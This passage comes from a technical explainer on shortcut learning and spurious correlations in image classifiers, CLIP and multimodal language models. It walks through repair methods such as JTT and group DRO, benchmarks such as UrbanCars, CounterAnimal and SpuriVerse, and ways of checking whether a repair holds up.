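3. Keep the original labels, and train the last layer or the whole network on the altered and unaltered images.

The carton watermark shows why this works. By the earlier estimates, 42% of carton images and 0.2% of other images have one, a ratio of 210. Adding a watermark to half of all images raises these shares to 71% and 50.1%, a ratio of 1.4. A watermark then raises the log-odds of "carton" by 0.35 instead of 5.3, provided that the network cannot tell the added watermarks from the original ones.

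To change backgrounds, a method can combine the object from one image with the surroundings from another. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) lists the Waterbirds accuracy of one such method, Decompose-and-Compose, as 92.3% in the worst group and 95.3% on average. This method uses heatmaps to separate the object from its surroundings, which is difficult when the cue lies on the object.

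SpuFix subtracts the contribution of Neuhaus and colleagues' cue components from the class score. It needs no training. If "hummingbird" leads by 3 points on a picture of an empty feeder, and the feeder component contributes 4 points to its score, subtracting that contribution leaves "hummingbird" 1 point behind. If a component responds to both the bird and the feeder, subtracting it also removes evidence for the bird.

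### Repairs that guess the groups

Networks often learn an easy cue first, so the mistakes of a briefly trained network may reveal the conflict images. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this idea into a method known as JTT:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Add extra copies of the listed images to the training set, so that each appears λ times.
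4. Train a new network on the enlarged set.

An older method, *Learning from Failure* (2020), trains two networks side by side and makes one of them rely on the cue as much as possible:

1. Train the biased network with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is its probability for the right class and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient is p^q times the usual one, so images that the network already gets right count for more.
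2. Compute the usual loss, −ln p, of both networks on each image.
3. Give the image the weight L_b / (L_b + L_f), where L_b is the loss of the biased network and L_f that of the final one.
4. Train the final network on the weighted images, and repeat all the steps until training ends.

Suppose the final network still gives the right class a probability of 0.5 for every image. If the biased network gives the right class a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.1 for a waterbird on land, the image on water gets a weight of 0.07 and the image on land gets 0.77.

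The table compares the methods on Waterbirds. The cost is the loss in average accuracy relative to ordinary training in the same paper.

| Method | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, repaired | Average, repaired | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling, Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 88.0% | 95.1% | 1.9 points |
| Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% | 93.5% | 3.5 points |
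| JTT, Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 4.0 points |
| Learning from Failure, Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 78.0% | 91.2% | 6.1 points |

Yazdan Parast and colleagues give an average of 93.3% for last-layer retraining, which suggests a cost of about 4 points.

Fewer than half of the images on JTT's list are conflict images; the rest show birds on their usual background. Liu and colleagues report how strongly each group was over-represented on the list. Combining those figures with the group sizes gives about 257 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. The list probably includes so many waterbirds on water because waterbirds are rare in the training set and the first network tended to predict "landbird".

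These images still helped, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without the waterbirds on water. When the researchers replaced every listed image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86.0%. Evidently the number of images from each group on the list matters, not which images they are.

Both methods also depend on group labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% for JTT and 44.1% for Learning from Failure. But a small number of labels can be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, but only 76.0% with a twentieth.

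*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) combines guessing the spurious cues with retraining the last layer. For each class, it collects held-out images that the network correctly assigns to that class and images of other classes that the network mistakes for it. It then looks for a few directions in the representation that are enough on their own to make the network predict that class for both sets. The new last layer is trained to classify the full representations correctly but to do badly on the part along these directions. The method assumes that whatever the two sets share is a spurious cue. Envelopes and cartons also share real properties, such as brown paper and folded flaps, so the method could suppress useful evidence for these classes.

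Rare classes raise a related problem, because their few training photographs may all show the same setting. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, compared a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 with one trained on a version in which some classes had few images. The two networks' heatmaps were similar for common classes but much less so for rare ones. Their method trains the network to produce compact heatmaps, and to make those for rare classes resemble those for common classes with a high predicted probability for the same image. However, a compact heatmap can still highlight a spurious cue such as a watermark, and differences between heatmaps do not prove that a network uses such a cue.

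### The assumption behind guessed groups

Li and colleagues object that removing shortcuts without any assumptions is theoretically impossible. Suppose an ornithologist and a landscape researcher have the same photographs with the same two labels, and in 5% of them the bird and the background point to different labels. Those photographs are valuable conflict images for the ornithologist, whose labels name the bird, but labelling mistakes for the landscape researcher, whose labels name the scene. A method that receives only the images and labels has to return the same classifier to both. Giving the 5% more weight helps the ornithologist but teaches the landscape researcher's network the mistakes.

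The best reply is that the methods do make an assumption, but often a reasonable one. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that a network with limited training fits the groups in which an easy cue holds and fails on the others. The validation groups add information about what someone considers a cue. This reply accepts the theoretical point and doesn't settle whether the assumption holds for a particular dataset. It is least likely to hold when the labels contain many mistakes or the network learns several cues at different times.

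### How fixing one cue can expose another

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two cues at once. Each image has a car in the centre, a background behind it and another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The backgrounds include alleys and forest roads, and the objects include fire hydrants and cows. Each cue matches the label in 95% of the training images, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25%, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

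The table shows accuracy on data like the training set and how many points it drops when a cue is uncommon for the class.

| Training | Cue labels for training | Accuracy | Background uncommon | Object uncommon | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
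| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| JTT, list made after one pass | None | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, list made after two passes | None | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

When group DRO used only background labels, accuracy fell by 26.9 points on images with an uncommon object, compared with 11.3 points for an ordinary network selected with the same labels. Li and colleagues conclude that correcting for one shortcut makes a network rely more on the other.

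Alternatively, the second shortcut may have been about as strong before the repair. Among images with an uncommon background, an uncommon object lowered accuracy by 53.9 points (68.5 minus 14.6) in the ordinary network and by 52.3 points in the repaired one. The object's influence grew only on images with a common background. In those images, the background had helped the ordinary network reach the right answer despite the misleading object, and the repair removed that help.

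The repair did harm under either interpretation. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 39.5% on images where both cues were uncommon, but fell from 86.5% to 69.1% on images where only the object was uncommon. The second kind of image is 19 times as common as the first in the training data.

Last-layer retraining left a drop of 45.2 points even with labels for both cues, while group DRO, which trained the whole network, left a drop of 16.4 points. The problem may therefore be partly in the representation. The refit may also have had too few images of the smallest groups because they are so rare.

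JTT's results depended on when the researchers made the list. On validation images in which neither cue predicted the label, after one pass the ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were a little above 71%. An early list therefore mainly captures conflicts with the background. A later one gives more weight to conflicts with the object, but neither list captures both cues well.

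### Several cues in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also looked for such trade-offs in ImageNet. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with different augmentations and tested the model on images with watermarks, altered textures and the mixed backgrounds of ImageNet-9. The texture test uses Stylized ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs that a program repainted in other styles.

| Augmentation | Ordinary accuracy | Change with watermark | Extra cartons recognised, out of 50 | Change with new textures | Effect of background class |
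|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | −25.4 | 15 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Texture | 75.9% | −25.9 | 18 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background | 76.0% | −25.0 | 18 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Watermark | 76.3% | −5.8 | 7 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | −6.2 | 5 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Texture augmentation improved the texture result by 5.4 points and made the other results slightly worse. The researchers count this as another case of Whac-A-Mole, but the evidence is much weaker than for UrbanCars. The increase on cartons is 3 images, and the background effect changed by half a point, or about 19 of ImageNet-9's 4,050 test images. Background augmentation even slightly reduced the loss from the watermark. JTT and Learning from Failure increased that loss by 0.8 to 1.0 points.

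The last row of the table is Li and colleagues' own method. It assumes that one last layer can't easily learn from incompatible augmentations, so it uses several:

1. Choose one augmentation for each known kind of cue, and also keep the unaltered images.
2. On a shared representation, fit a separate last layer to each version of the images.
3. Fit a further layer that recognises which augmentation an image has had.
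4. For a new image, combine the class scores of the separate layers, with more weight for those that the further layer considers relevant.

On UrbanCars, Last Layer Ensemble averaged 96.7% accuracy and dropped by only 2.1 points with an uncommon background, 2.7 with an uncommon object and 5.9 with both. For this experiment, the researchers trained the whole network and swapped backgrounds and objects between the classes. When they replaced the layer in step 3 with a plain average of the scores on ImageNet, the drop in accuracy from the watermark rose from 6.2 to 17.8 points.

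These tests favour the method because the training and test images come from similar programs. For example, style transfer produced both the texture augmentation and Stylized ImageNet, where the drop shrank by 8.4 points. On ImageNet-R, which consists of independently made artistic renditions, the drop shrank by only 1.3 points. The ensemble also handles only the kinds of cue that someone has identified.

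### Generated training images

If conflict images are too rare, an image generator can make more of them. Yazdan Parast and colleagues did this as follows:

1. From each class, take the training images with the lowest loss, which mostly agree with the cue.
2. Teach a text-to-image model an artificial word for the appearance of each class, using 20 to 40 example images.
3. Find the object in each image with a segmentation model, and let the generator replace it with an object of the other class on the same background.
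4. Discard an image if the original classifier still gives the old class a high probability, or if the new object contributes too little to the new class.
5. Retrain the classifier on the original and generated images.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.0%, about the same as with last-layer retraining. It was 91.3% without the filter in step 4 and 88.9% without the artificial word. Average accuracy also rose, from 90.2% to 93.6%. The low starting point suggests that this average gives conflict images more weight than the averages of Sagawa and colleagues do. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 42.2% to 85.8%, but average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%.

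The reported uncertainty of 0.1 points on Waterbirds covers only the variation between retraining runs. The result also changed with the number of examples for the artificial word, from 89.9% with 20 to 93.0% with 30 and 90.3% with 40. A lead of a point or less over another method is therefore not meaningful.

Generated images can also introduce a new shortcut. If they are nearly all conflict images, a network could learn to follow the background in real photographs and do the opposite when it detects traces of the generator. It would do well on the enlarged training set and fail on real conflict images. The Waterbirds test images did not come from the generator, so the 93.0% is evidence against a severe problem of this kind.

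### Pruned training sets and coresets

Removing images can also weaken a correlation. Data pruning removes images that seem uninformative, and coreset selection picks a small subset to replace the whole set. The main purpose of both is to reduce the computation needed for training, but they also change the balance of the groups. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this effect on ten datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. One of the scores they used to rank images, EL2N, measures how far a network's probabilities are from the correct answer, so hard images score high. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the images.

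| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| Hardest images | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| Easiest images | 30.2% | 79.0% |
| Balanced as far as possible with group labels | 83.3% | 71.1% |

Pruning a dataset to keep the hardest images helps on Waterbirds, because conflict images there tend to be hard, but it does harm on CelebA. Anyone who uses pruning by difficulty as a repair should therefore check its effect on each group.

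Very small subsets are riskier still. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept less than about 10% of Waterbirds, selecting the hardest images gave poor worst-group accuracy, even though the spurious cue predicted the label less well than in the other subsets. When they fixed the number of images per group and varied only the difficulty, the hardest images gave results similar to or worse than those from random images, possibly because difficulty scores also pick out mislabelled and very unusual images. Random selection within each group is therefore safer for subsampling.

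### Checking the repair

A higher worst-group accuracy shows that the classifier improved on the groups someone defined. The following checks can reveal whether the repair works more widely:

1. Repeat the experiment that revealed the cue, with the same control, on photographs that played no part in the repair. Vary the cue as well. After training with added watermarks, for example, test other characters, sizes and positions.
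2. Run the original errors again, and count how many the repair corrected and how many previously right answers it spoiled. Report every group as well as the average.
3. Test other cues, separately and together. Someone who had checked only the background on UrbanCars would have missed the larger loss from the object.
4. Collect photographs from a new source, such as real waterbirds on land instead of pasted ones. If the repair used edited or generated images, this also shows whether the classifier relies on traces of the editing.
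5. Choose all settings on validation groups, and use the final test groups only once. Suppose 20 settings all have a true worst-group accuracy of 88%, and someone compares them on 133 images. Each measurement has a standard error of 2.8 points, so if their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 93% by luck. On new images, it would fall back to about 88%.

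## Shortcuts in models pretrained on web images

Many current systems start from a model trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images. Larger models of this kind make fewer errors, but they still rely on cues, which can differ from those that models learn from ImageNet.

### Matching images to text

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image x into a representation h(x), and the other turns a text into a list of numbers of the same length. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a text for each class, such as "A photo of a tricycle". The score of class k is

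sₖ = h(x) · tₖ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖tₖ‖),

where tₖ is the list for that text, and the highest score wins. The texts take the place of the last layer, so the classifier needs no labelled images. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

Captions can also create spurious correlations. They don't mark which part of the image they describe, so if most images with "polar bear" in the caption contain snow, a model can learn to use snow as a cue for those words. *From What to How* (2025) documents over 220 failure cases in CLIP models, some due to spurious visual correlations and others to ambiguous words such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", or writing in the image. CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers were, but much worse at handling ambiguous words and writing in images.

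CLIP can learn to rely on backgrounds during pretraining. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP, which had not been fitted to the Waterbirds training set, recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. Each type did better on its usual background, so the results can't be explained by one background making all birds harder to recognise.

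The choice of last layer matters here too. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, fitting a linear last layer to ImageNet on top of CLIP's frozen image network removed much of CLIP's advantage on images without the usual cues. Since the image network didn't change, the new last layer must have caused the drop.

### CounterAnimal

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes largely from tests built around ImageNet. On the carton watermark, for example, CLIP lost far less accuracy than a ResNet-50. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, object that such tests flatter models trained on other data, which may rely on cues that the tests don't contain. They built CounterAnimal to look for CLIP's own cues:

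1. Choose animals from the ImageNet classes and collect 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations.
2. Remove wrong labels, damaged pictures, and pictures in which the animal is small or largely hidden.
3. Label the backgrounds by hand, for example as snow, grass or water.
4. Classify the photographs with one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million images from LAION. Keep the animals for which accuracy differs by more than 5 points between backgrounds.
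5. Put the background with the highest accuracy in the easy group and the one with the lowest in the hard group.

The dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in step 4 and called the second set CounterAnimal-I. The table shows accuracy on CounterAnimal and the drop in accuracy from easy to hard on both sets.

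| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 11.8 |
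| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The ImageNet ViT-B/16 lost much less accuracy than the CLIP models of the same size on CounterAnimal, but about as much on CounterAnimal-I. The apparent difference in robustness therefore depends partly on which model was used to choose the photographs, consistent with the objection. But the ImageNet models also lost accuracy on CounterAnimal, and one of them, the ResNet-50, lost as much as OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

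Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data help, but that more data alone does not. Among the models trained on two billion LAION images, the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs shrank from 24.2 points for ViT-B/32 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. ViT-B/32 got 27% of the easy photographs and 51% of the hard ones wrong, while ViT-bigG/14 got 12% and 23% wrong. The larger model made fewer than half as many errors in each group, but both models' error rates were still about 1.9 times as high on the hard backgrounds as on the easy ones.

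To check whether the hard backgrounds are rare on the web, the researchers searched LAION-5B for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds in the 100 most relevant images. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals listed. Some counts were very small, such as one flamingo on water and none against the sky, but the overall pattern fits the idea that CLIP learned the animals' usual backgrounds.

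### Why captions do not prevent shortcuts

One might expect captions to help because they can describe the background as well as the object. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that a simplified, linear version of CLIP can still learn a shortcut. In their model, the core feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with standard deviation σ_core. The cue averages +μ or −μ, with standard deviation σ_cue, and matches the label in a share p of the training pairs. If the cue is strong and p is close to 1, the error rate on images where the cue and the object conflict is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

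κ = (σ²_core + 2 − 2μp) / √[(1 + σ²_core)²σ²_core + (2μp − 1)²σ²_cue].

With σ_core = 1, σ_cue = 0.5, μ = 2 and p almost 1, κ is −0.4, so the error rate is at least 66% when the cue and object disagree. It is at most 2% when they agree.

The researchers also fine-tuned real CLIP models on objects from nine classes against coloured backgrounds. Each class had its own background colour in 80% of the training images, but appeared on other classes' colours in the test images. A ViT-B/16 got 71.2% of the test images right before fine-tuning. Afterwards it got 21.0% right if the captions named only the object, and 1.3% if it was trained on ordinary labels. Naming the background colour in the captions too did not protect the model, which then got 1.7% right.

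### How much of the gap comes from backgrounds

CounterAnimal compares different photographs, so the animals in the hard group may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as their pose or size. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used a heatmap method to identify errors driven by the background. They grouped similar squares of each image, hid one group at a time from CLIP, and measured how much the image's similarity to the predicted class fell. If the important squares lay mostly outside the object, they counted the error as driven by the background.

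The CLIP model, a ViT-B/16, misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. These errors affected 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group, so they explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. About 60% of all errors were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar called a cheetah.

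This method probably underestimates the effect of backgrounds, because a heatmap can't highlight the snow missing from a picture of a polar bear on grass. A missing background can also make a classifier confuse similar animals.

Removing the background from both groups is a better test. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) did this with OCCAM, which uses a mask to isolate the object before classifying it. For two of the CLIP models, the gaps were about 10 and 6 points both with and without OCCAM, so backgrounds alone can't explain them. The gaps in CounterAnimal probably come from both background effects and other differences between the photographs.

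Agarwal and colleagues also built a test set, COVAR, in which an image editor puts objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 kinds of background. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of the drop may come from damage done by the editing, since the originals were unedited, so the comparison needs a control like Mixed-Same in ImageNet-9.

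### Missed objects and false sightings in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, present a way to find such a model's cues from its answers alone:

1. Ask GPT-4 for 32 things that often appear with the object, and filter out parts of the object and things that are hard to detect.
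2. Use an object detector to rank a large set of images by how clearly each suggested cue is present.
3. Take the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking, and ask the model in three different wordings whether the object is in the image.
4. Calculate the difference in "yes" answers between the two ends, and keep the cue with the largest difference.

When images contain the object, the difference in accuracy with and without the cue shows how often the model misses the object because the cue is absent. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When images don't contain the object, the difference shows how often the cue leads the model to report it anyway.

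The table gives the share of "yes" answers with and without the cue, averaged over 100 ImageNet classes and over the everyday objects in COCO, another collection of photographs.

| Model | Object present, ImageNet | Object present, COCO | Object absent, ImageNet | Object absent, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.4% / 91.7% | 95.3% / 80.1% | 12.1% / 0.5% | 13.5% / 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% / 83.3% | 96.9% / 86.4% | 18.8% / 1.9% | 6.8% / 0.3% |
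| Llama-3.2-11B | 90.6% / 72.9% | 95.0% / 80.0% | 9.0% / 0.5% | 18.1% / 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 93.0% / 77.3% | 95.6% / 79.6% | 18.4% / 1.0% | 21.8% / 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% / 83.8% | 88.0% / 67.6% | 5.2% / 0.2% | 11.2% / 1.4% |

Qwen3.5-9B came out in February 2026, so newer models have the problem too. Its gaps were larger than Qwen2-VL's on ImageNet and smaller on COCO. Because it is a small model, its results may not hold for the largest models of 2026. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models.

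Two things probably inflate the gaps. First, Step 4 keeps the largest of many differences, each with a standard error of about 6 points (given 50 images at each end and an accuracy of about 90%). The researchers report that the gaps are significantly larger than a random baseline, but chance may still explain part of their size. Second, some sightings counted as false may be correct, because an image with a strong cue for an object is more likely than others to contain that object without a label.

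Changing the prompt brought little improvement. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the image before answering reduced false sightings with the cue from 9.5% to 4.0%, but it also reduced recognition of objects without the cue from 91.9% to 82.3%. The model had mainly become less likely to answer "yes".

The researchers also fitted linear classifiers (linear probes) to the output of a vision encoder, the part of a multimodal model that turns the image into numbers. Accuracy was about 6 points lower without the cue, similar to the gap for Qwen2-VL. They conclude that the fault already exists in the encoder. However, the probes may have learned the cue themselves, so probes fitted to balanced images would test the encoder better.

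### SpuriVerse

SpurLens starts from suggested cues, whereas *Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from errors. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. It then attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and people agreed in 194 cases. For each of these cases, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* kept the 124 correlations for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. For example, ski poles make a model answer "skiing" when the person is walking.

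They tested 15 models from 2025 and earlier. Guessing would give 40.7%.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
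| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% on the original images is largely a result of selection, because every one was an image it had got wrong. Other models may find the same questions hard, so the low scores on these images don't show how often the models fail in general. The generated images give a fairer comparison, although their selection also favoured large effects. The last column uses random questions from the same sources, which may be easier. Comparing scores on generated images with and without the cue would better isolate the cue's effect.

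Llama-3.2-90B did worse than the smaller 11B version on both sets with cues. A prompt that warned about spurious features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the generated images from 42.9% to 58.1%. Similar prompts helped less in SpurLens.

The researchers also tested whether training on some correlations helps with others. They fine-tuned two models on generated images for most of the correlations and evaluated them on about 25 held-out ones. On the original images, Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 35.2% to 78.4%. But on the other questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 56.8% and Qwen's from 81.2% to 67.2%.

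The researchers suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading cues and had previously relied on shortcuts for some correct answers. But the models may also have learned to avoid whichever answer the most obvious feature suggests. That rule would work on a test of misleading images but fail on ordinary ones. Mixing ordinary questions into the fine-tuning data reduced the loss, but it also reduced the gain.

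### Camera and compression traces

Resizing leaves traces in an image that people can't see, as Saleknia and Sabokrou showed, and so do cameras and file compression. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks learn these traces because they correlate with what the images show. For example, among 40 million LAION images with camera data, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

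In ImageNet, an image's class is only weakly associated with its JPEG settings. Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.047 for the 1,000-class set and 0.067 for the full collection. Without a correction for the large number of classes, chance alone would give about 0.03 and 0.04. Networks trained on the full collection were more sensitive to the traces these settings leave, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

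Controlled experiments give better evidence. In one set of experiments, each ImageNet class was assigned one of 22 JPEG settings, and the proportion of its images with that setting was varied. As the correlation between class and setting grew, the JPEG settings became easier to predict from a ResNet-50's representation, as did resizing, camera make and aperture. When the correlation was strong, the network was less accurate on ordinary test images.

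To see whether captions have the same effect, they trained CLIP-type networks on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images. They strengthened the natural link between topic and camera settings in one set and weakened it in another. They then tested whether the networks, given a photograph, could find one of the same subject taken with a different type of camera. Networks trained with a stronger link were more easily misled by photographs of other subjects taken with the same type of camera as the given photograph.

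Random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey during training greatly reduced this sensitivity. A repair aimed at JPEG traces also reduced sensitivity to other traces, unlike the repairs Li and colleagues tested on UrbanCars.

Diagnosing these errors involves checking how the photographs were made. If all the misclassified bicycles come from one phone and the correctly classified ones from another, an easy first test is to save both sets at the same size and compression and classify them again. This can't remove every trace of the camera, so photographing the same bicycles with both phones is a better test.

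### Natural signals that act like backdoors

A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker plants in training images so that it later triggers a chosen answer. *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) looks for patterns in ImageNet that act like backdoors although nobody planted them. The study searched for signals strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance. The remaining signals changed networks' predictions in predictable ways. Their effects were more specific than those of general image damage and carried over between network designs.

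Attackers usually need access to a model to find a pattern that misleads it. Mandal and colleagues derived theirs from the dataset, so the weakness plausibly comes from the data rather than a quirk of one network. They recommend that audits treat such correlations as a security risk as well as a source of bias. For an ordinary error, though, such a pattern is only a possible cause until removing it from the misclassified photograph changes the model's prediction.

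### Diagnosis without the weights or the training data

Companies often publish neither a model's weights nor its training data. The table shows which diagnostic steps remain possible.

| Step | Weights available, data not | Only answers available |
|---|---|---|
| Check the label, other objects and missing classes | Yes | Yes |
| Count cues in the training data | Only in a similar public collection | Only in a similar public collection |
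| Inspect units of the representation | Yes | No |
| Make heatmaps | Yes | Only by hiding parts of the image, and roughly |
| Group errors or rank images by a cue | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the cue and compare with a control | Yes | Yes |
| Refit the last layer | Yes, with new labelled images | No |
| Trace an error to training images | No | No |

The editing experiment loses little when we can see only a model's answers, because it compares the answers to two versions of each photograph. If a service gives no probabilities, we can count right and wrong answers, or repeat each question several times if the answers vary. The wording and the choices should be the same for both versions, with the order of the choices varied. We should also record the model's version, because the company may replace it before the test is finished.

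Locating the fault is harder. With a CLIP-type model, rewriting the class texts is a partial substitute for refitting the last layer, because it changes the text embeddings tₖ but not the image representation h(x). If the text "a tricycle, a vehicle with three wheels" corrects many bicycle errors without causing errors on real tricycles, the representation must contain information that the original text did not use. If no wording helps, the fault may still be outside the representation, because texts can produce only some of the possible last layers.

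A better prompt can show that a multimodal language model had the information it needed. When a prompt fails, the model may still have had that information, but checking directly requires access to its representation.
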